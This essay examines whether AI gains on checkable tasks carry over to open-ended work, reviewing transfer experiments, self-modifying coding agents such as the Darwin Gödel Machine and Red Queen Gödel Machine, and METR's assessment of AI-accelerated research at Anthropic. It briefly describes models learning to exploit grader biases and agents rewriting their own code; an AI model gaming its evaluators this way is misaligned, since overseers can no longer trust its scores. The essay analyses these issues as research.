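That part of the argument has a different weakness, because people give AI harder and vaguer tasks as it improves. If OpenAI's staff did this between June and October, the success rate for tasks of a given length would rise less than the models' ability, or not at all. Four months is also a short period for estimating a growth rate. The internal data are therefore good evidence that benchmark horizons don't translate directly into hours of office work, but weaker evidence that AI is improving slowly at that work.

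### Todd's case that progress is fast everywhere

Benjamin Todd accepts that models are worse at tasks that are hard to check, and estimates that they are a couple of years behind on them. But he denies that this will hold AI back for long. He looked for kinds of work in which AI isn't improving rapidly and found hardly any. His evidence includes LMCA and TasteVal, along with examples from law, finance and writing.

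Some of the evidence is persuasive. A benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey sets realistic legal tasks. GPT-5.4 could not complete any in March 2026, but by November GPT-6.2 completed about 16%. Todd's links for the two scores appear to lead to different versions of the benchmark, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. Ken Griffin, who runs one of the world's largest hedge funds, dismissed most AI output as "garbage" in January 2026. Four months later, he said AI agents were doing in hours or days what people with advanced degrees in finance usually did in weeks or months.

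The sales figures are harder to interpret. Spending on AI for legal work roughly tripled in 2026, but buyers may be paying for help with routine documents. Todd also reports that AI wrote more than a quarter of the text in about 20% of books, and that these books earned about 10% of revenue. On average, they earned less than half as much as other books. People do buy them, but low prices or a large number of titles could explain the sales as easily as good writing could.

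Creative writing scores on Arena have risen steadily, which shows that voters prefer newer models to older ones. Arena doesn't compare the models with professional writers, but a New York Times quiz did, and readers preferred AI-generated text to that of authors such as Ursula Le Guin more than half the time. This result is surprising and supports Todd's view, although liking a short passage is different from wanting to read a whole novel.

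Todd concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, though probably still fast. This matters because critics worry most about those abilities. On the trend Todd cites, models won't match human experts on LMCA until 2028, whereas they already beat the best recruited experts on TasteVal. The comparison is consistent with either a steady delay of about two years or a growing one, since a single crossing point for each test can't distinguish them.

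Naam and Todd therefore disagree less about current abilities than their titles suggest. Both accept that AI does worse on messy work than on benchmarks. They disagree about how quickly that is changing, and each relies on evidence with a serious weakness. Naam's data come from real work, but they cover only a few months, and the mix of tasks changed during that time. Todd has longer trends, but many of them come from tests designed to be scorable.

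### Is verifiability only a matter of degree?

Todd gives two reasons to expect the gains to carry over to open-ended work. One is that verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on tasks that are hard to check, but take longer. The other is that models generalise from tasks that are easy to check to those that aren't.

The experiments with rubrics support the idea that training can work without an exact checker. But it can take far longer, since an expert comparison like GDPval's takes thousands of times as long as running a test suite. Extra time also doesn't remove a grader's biases, and the longer a model trains, the more it can learn to exploit them, as with the medical rubrics.

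When an AI company trains a model directly on open-ended work, the resulting improvement isn't transfer from verifiable tasks. If a model gets better at legal tasks because its developer paid lawyers to write rubrics, we learn little about how it will do in fields where nobody has paid for rubrics. It is hard for outsiders to tell transfer from the effects of direct training because companies don't publish what they train on.

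### How skill could carry over

Training on code and mathematics could plausibly help with open-ended work. A model that learns to test its program before submitting it may also reread a client's brief before sending a report. Reinforcement learning also teaches models to reason for longer, and they can use that time to draw on anything they learned in pretraining, including law or history. Better reasoning might also make models better judges, which would make the scores that developers use to train them on open-ended work more accurate. METR's result on philosophical arguments suggests that better reasoning hasn't yet made models judge as well as humans do.

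Open-ended work also has parts that are easy to check, and errors in those parts can limit the quality of the whole. Todd writes that a year ago AI made too many spreadsheet errors for its financial projections to be useful, but that it can now often produce a useful one in a single attempt. Suppose a usable projection needs both a correct spreadsheet and sensible assumptions, and that these are independent. If the share of correct spreadsheets rises from 30% to 95% while the share with sensible assumptions stays at 60%, the share of usable projections rises from 18% to 57%.

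In this example, performance on an open-ended task improves very quickly and then stops at 60%, although the model's judgement hasn't improved at all. This could explain why indices like the Remote Labor Index have risen so fast, and it is a reason to be careful about extending those trends. Judgement may still be improving, as LMCA suggests. Grading the parts of a project separately could show whether it is, but a rising score for whole projects can't.

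### What training experiments have found

To test for transfer, researchers have to train copies of the same model on different material and change nothing else. A new commercial model can't provide this evidence because its developer usually changes the pretraining, training tasks and graders all at once.

*To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi et al., 2024) compared models pretrained only on ordinary text with models also pretrained on code. In relative terms, the models trained on code scored up to 8.2% higher on natural-language reasoning and 4.2% higher on world knowledge, and a judge preferred their free-form answers 6.6% more often. These effects are modest, but the preference result is one of the few to show that code helps with work that has no answer key. The models were tiny by current standards, with at most 2.8 billion parameters.

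When a model is trained further, whether its gains carry over seems to depend as much on the method as on the subject. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan and colleagues examined more than 20 openly available models given extra training in reasoning. Most of those that had become good at mathematics had improved little at other things. The researchers then trained versions of Qwen3-14B only on mathematics. The gains carried over well to other subjects when they used reinforcement learning, but the model often got worse at those subjects when it learned to imitate worked solutions. Their analysis suggests that imitation changed the model's internal workings much more than reinforcement learning did, and so overwrote abilities it already had.

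Transfer also depends on the target field. Cheng and colleagues, in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), trained models on six kinds of checkable problem. The models improved at mathematics, code and science even when the training problems came from other fields, but they improved much at logic puzzles, simulations and questions about tables only when they practised on them directly. The researchers link this to pretraining, in which models see a great deal of mathematics, code and science and much less of the other three. If they are right, reinforcement learning mostly helps a model use what it already knows. Transfer would then be more likely in fields like law, which have an enormous written record, than in work whose skills people seldom write down.

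These experiments are good evidence that reinforcement learning on checkable problems can help with related ones. They provide much less evidence about open-ended work, because most of their tests have answer keys too. The models are also small and more than a year old, and gains may transfer better in larger ones.

Trends in commercial models suggest that transfer has limits even among tasks a program can score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML, which sets unusual machine learning problems and doesn't let models use outside tools. Companies had not focused their reinforcement learning on that setup, so if the gains spread easily, progress there should have sped up too. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before the first reasoning models, so it could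 have missed a real speed-up.

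## Can a search be aimed at general intelligence itself?

If skill at checkable tasks carries over only partly, a search that rewards code and mathematics may leave other abilities behind. Aiming the search at general intelligence directly would avoid this, but it would need a score to aim with. A sceptic can turn that requirement into an argument:

1. An automated search finds only what its score rewards. The score has to be cheap enough to run on thousands of candidates, and accurate enough that the search can't raise it by exploiting mistakes.
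2. Nobody has a score like that for general intelligence.
3. Automated search therefore can't produce general intelligence by itself.

The claim that nobody has such a score is well supported. Universal intelligence is impossible to compute, capability indices mostly cover tasks a program can grade, and judges are slow, biased or both.

A search may find abilities that its score does not directly reward. Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the next token, yet the model learns to translate, summarise and do some arithmetic because those skills help with prediction. Similarly, natural selection produced human intelligence by favouring survival and reproduction, though it took billions of years. So a search may not need a score for general intelligence if the only way to keep raising some easier-to-measure score is to find more general abilities. It is unclear how far a narrow score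 can take a search before the gains stop, or stop spreading to other tasks.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove the change is an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, since a tool that helps one coding agent may confuse another. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test.

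The system starts with one coding agent, a language model with code that gives it tools and instructions. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The agent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new agent then takes the benchmark and joins the archive if it can still edit code. The language model itself does not change.

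After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves new abilities, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, and making several attempts and having a model choose the best. Progress soon levelled off when the original agent made all the changes, so it helped that the agents making the changes were improving too.

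The Polyglot run also shows how selection inflates a score. The best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used in the search, but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. Some of its lead on the 50 tasks was probably luck or a good fit to those tasks.

Gains carried over between the two benchmarks, but unevenly. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about 89% of the way from the original agent's score to the score reached by searching on Polyglot itself. The agent that evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, only 15% of the way to the score reached by searching there. SWE-bench tasks can require changes to several files, while Polyglot tasks mostly involve writing one file from scratch, so the more demanding benchmark may have led to more widely useful tools. The evolved agent also outperformed the original with another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scoring 59.5%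 on SWE-bench against 19.0%.

This method depends on the fact that rewriting an agent is itself a coding task. An agent that got better at writing poetry would not necessarily get better at editing its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each agent two parts, one that does the task and one that rewrites the agent. The rewriting part can also rewrite itself, so the system can improve how it rewrites agents.

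The new system did about as well as its predecessor on Polyglot. It also worked on two tasks outside ordinary programming. In the first, agents predicted whether a conference had accepted or rejected a research paper. Their accuracy on unseen papers rose from 0% to 71%, compared with 63% for a reviewing agent that people had designed. The original agent scored zero only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. In the second, agents wrote reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. The search scored them on getting the robot to walk, but the best agents could also write reward functions that made it jump.

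To test whether the method of improvement was itself general, Zhang and colleagues moved the evolved agents to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the part that does the rewriting and let it produce 50 new agents. They then measured

$$\text{imp@50} = \text{test score of the best new agent} - \text{test score of the starting agent}.$$

The original rewriting part achieved 0, and one that had evolved on paper review and robotics achieved 0.63. Taking only the rewriting part from the earlier runs gave almost the same result, 0.62, but taking only the task-solving part gave 0.10. The evolved systems had added features that would be useful for almost any task, such as a record of which earlier changes had helped.

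This is good evidence that some skill at improving agents is general, but it doesn't show that the skill raises the limit on what a search can reach. The agents started from zero again, partly because of the answer format. When the original system could rewrite its own method for 200 rounds, it reached 0.61, compared with 0.64 for a system that started with the evolved agents, a difference that could easily be chance.

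### Replacing the evaluator during the search

In both systems, people chose the benchmark, and the agents could not change it. Alex Iacob, a PhD student quoted in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis*, argues that the benchmark therefore limits how good such an agent can become. Once the benchmark can no longer distinguish better agents from worse ones, the search cannot select the better ones.

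*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this by improving the evaluator as well. It takes its name from the character in Lewis Carroll who has to keep running to stay in the same place. The search works roughly as follows:

1. For a fixed period, one AI evaluator grades all the agents.
2. Meanwhile, the search also develops rival evaluators and tests them on examples with trusted answers, such as proofs that people have graded.
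3. At the end of the period, a rival replaces the current evaluator only if it does better on those examples.
4. The system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, and a new period begins.

The trusted examples limit how far the evaluator can drift. If each evaluator's measured accuracy is within $\eta$ of its true accuracy $Q$ on those examples, then

$$Q(\text{new}) \geq Q(\text{old}) - 2\eta.$$

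For instance, if the measurement error is at most 3 percentage points, a replacement can be at most 6 points worse than the evaluator it replaces. The table compares the results with those of a similar search that kept its evaluator fixed.

| Task | How the agents' final work was scored | Fixed evaluator | Red Queen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code (DeepSWE) | Tests on unseen tasks | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Research papers | Share accepted by four AI reviewers | 21.8% | 38.8% |
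| Olympiad proofs | Average mark from three AI graders, out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 |
| Robot reward design | Jumping, after a search on walking | 0.306 | 0.365 |

The coding result is the most convincing because ordinary tests confirmed it. The two searches did about equally well at first, but then the one with a fixed evaluator stopped finding better agents while the other kept improving. The AI reviewer added information that the tests alone didn't provide. The robotics result is a modest sign of transfer to a different task. All five Red Queen runs produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of five runs with a fixed evaluator.

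The results for papers and proofs are much weaker. The four AI reviewers accepted 2%, 43%, 81% and 29% of papers by the same Red Queen writer, so the average depends as much on the choice of reviewers as on the papers, and no person reviewed any of them. The gain on proofs took about four times as much searching. A human-designed prover averaged 4.07, a difference within the margin of error, and wrote more proofs that earned full marks.

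Replacing the evaluator also moves the limit but doesn't remove it, because the trusted examples stay the same. Iacob and colleagues accept that these examples may limit how good an evaluator can get, so they also rewarded new paper reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. This corrected a bias toward AI-written papers, which a reviewer from the fixed search had accepted 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. But rewarding all such rejections would be a mistake once some of those papers were good.

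For general intelligence, the trusted examples would have to be human judgments about which systems are more capable overall. People can make these judgments for current systems, though slowly and with much disagreement. It is hard to see how they could make them reliably for systems whose work they can't evaluate.

### When a score points the wrong way

Even an accurate score can mislead a search. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's run on SWE-bench, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded both ancestors.

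One remedy is to judge an agent partly by its descendants. The Huxley–Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places among the successors of the Darwin version, pools the results of an agent and everything built from it. Suppose agent A passes 5 of 10 tasks and its descendants pass 25 of 90, while agent B passes 3 of 10 and its descendants pass 45 of 90. A scores higher on its own, but B and its descendants together pass 48% of their tasks, compared with 30% for A and its descendants, so the search builds on B.

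Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed the more radical remedy of ignoring the goal altogether. In an experiment published in 2011, they evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. An ordinary search scored each robot by how close it finished to the exit. The harder maze was deceptive, because the paths towards the exit were dead ends and the real route began by leading away from it. A robot that had only started along the real route therefore scored worse than one stuck behind a wall near the exit.

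Their alternative, novelty search, scored a robot by how different its finishing point was from those of other robots:

$$\text{novelty}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{distance}(x, x_i),$$

where $x$ is where the robot finished and $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are the $k$ nearest finishing points of other robots, past and present. If the three nearest are 2, 3 and 4 units away, the robot's novelty is 3. Once many robots have finished in a dead end, finishing there earns almost nothing, so the search is pushed to explore elsewhere. Novelty search found the exit in 39 of 40 runs, and the search that rewarded closeness to the exit found it in 3 of 40.

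The maze shows that a search can fail to reach a goal because it measures progress by resemblance to that goal. A search for general intelligence could have the same problem if the systems that lead to it do badly on today's benchmarks. For decades, neural networks were an unpromising approach to many tasks. But the maze was designed to be deceptive, so we can't infer from it how often real research problems are deceptive. The steady gains from lowering pretraining loss suggest that some are not.

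Later researchers tried to define what such a search should produce. In 2024 Edward Hughes and colleagues called a system open-ended if, as Zhang and colleagues summarise the definition, an observer finds the things it produces both novel and learnable. Let $\ell_t(T)$ be the observer's expected error in predicting the system's $T$-th product after studying the first $t$. Then the two conditions are

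$$\text{novel: for every } t \text{ and } T \text{ there is a } T' > T \text{ with } \ell_t(T') > \ell_t(T),$$

$$\text{learnable: } \ell_{t'}(T) < \ell_t(T) \text{ whenever } t < t' < T.$$

Novelty means that however much the observer has studied, some later products will be harder to predict. Learnability means that studying more of the earlier products makes the later ones easier to predict. Physics since 1900 plausibly meets both conditions. A physicist from 1900 would be baffled by a paper from 1950, but less so after reading the papers in between. A screen of random static isn't learnable, because watching more of it doesn't help the observer predict the next image. A machine that prints multiplication tables soon stops being novel, because the observer learns to predict its output.

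### Does novelty need a judge too?

Novelty search still has a score, and someone has to design it. Lehman and Stanley counted robots as different only if they finished in different places, regardless of route or speed. This suited a closed maze, where exploring every finishing point eventually leads to the exit. When Lehman and Stanley opened a gap in the outer wall, robots could score as novel by wandering ever further into the empty space outside, and novelty search rarely found the exit.

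The space of possible programs or scientific ideas is more like the open maze, because almost everything new in it is worthless. The definition of open-endedness excludes pure noise, but it doesn't require what a system produces to be useful. A system that invents ever more elaborate board games could satisfy both conditions without getting better at anything else. The definition also depends on the observer, because what one observer can learn from may look like noise to another.

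Researchers now often use language models to judge whether what a search produces is interesting to people. This makes open-ended search practical, but the search can then exploit the learned judge, as a search for good essays can. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids this by measuring progress with a benchmark. Its exploration is still open-ended because its archive provides variety.

Defenders of novelty can reply that it is much easier to judge whether two things differ than which of them is more intelligent. This advantage weakens the claim that a search needs an accurate score for its final goal. But someone or something still has to recognise a generally intelligent system when the search produces one, and keep the search from wandering until then.

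### Can laboratories do without a single score?

AI companies have made their models much more capable without agreeing on a score for general intelligence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a list of what Anthropic showed to outside evaluators, including measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts of future models' scores. Each measure only has to work for part of the process. Researchers can use loss to guide pretraining, checkers and rubrics to guide reinforcement learning, and a capability index to compare the finished models, and they can decide what to do when these measures conflict.

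Using several scores also helps to catch errors in each one, as the comparison of GPT-4.5 and o3 showed. It helps less with errors that the scores share, such as their emphasis on checkable work.

A sceptic can accept all of this, because the argument is only about what automated search can do by itself. If researchers have to weigh the scores against each other, they are supplying the missing part of the evaluation. In that case, the argument implies that progress will depend on human judgement, not that it will stop. This matters less if AI can take over the judgement too. TasteVal suggests that models can already choose good experiments when given a numerical goal, but it does not suggest that they can choose the goal themselves.

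Another reply to the sceptic is that a search could aim at learning efficiency, following Chollet's definition of intelligence. Its designers would not have to list every skill that matters, because a system that learned new tasks quickly could acquire the ones they left out. The imp@50 measure moves towards this by recording how much a system achieves within a fixed number of attempts at an unfamiliar task.

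Measuring learning efficiency still requires a score for each task the system learns. In the *Hyperagents* experiment, that score came from human grades for mathematics solutions. Measuring imp@50 once for each of 1,000 candidates would also require building and testing 50,000 agents. It is an open question whether quick learning on tasks with reliable scores predicts quick learning on tasks without them.

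### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

A company's research programme is also a search for more capable AI, carried out by people and models together. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure how much that search had sped up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, reviewed internal data and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

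METR's main measure was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. The difference could mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

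The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The values differ because the index has no fixed scale.

Taking the other evidence into account, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the effects of the different causes add together, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

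In informal polls, staff reported much larger gains in their own work, saying on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey, partly because people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives another large figure, an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

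AI can speed up individual people's work much more than it speeds up the company. Suppose AI makes people 12 times faster at 55% of the work needed to improve a model and no faster at the rest, which might include waiting for training runs. The whole process then takes 0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.50 of the original time, so it is only about twice as fast.

AI's contribution is the most disputed part. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic was simply late to adopt large-scale reinforcement learning, AI assistance may have contributed much less than 80%. OpenAI's similar speed-up came in 2024, when coding agents were still too weak to explain it. METR partly agrees. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI's share has grown since then.

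Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic described them as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, but readers still have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

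The result matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic reaches this threshold when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR is more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It considers it plausible that models from July had crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

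The assessment provides less evidence about general intelligence. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far the speedup extends to more complex work. METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs that it might soon. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. In that example, AI speeds up the search, but people still decide which ideas to try.
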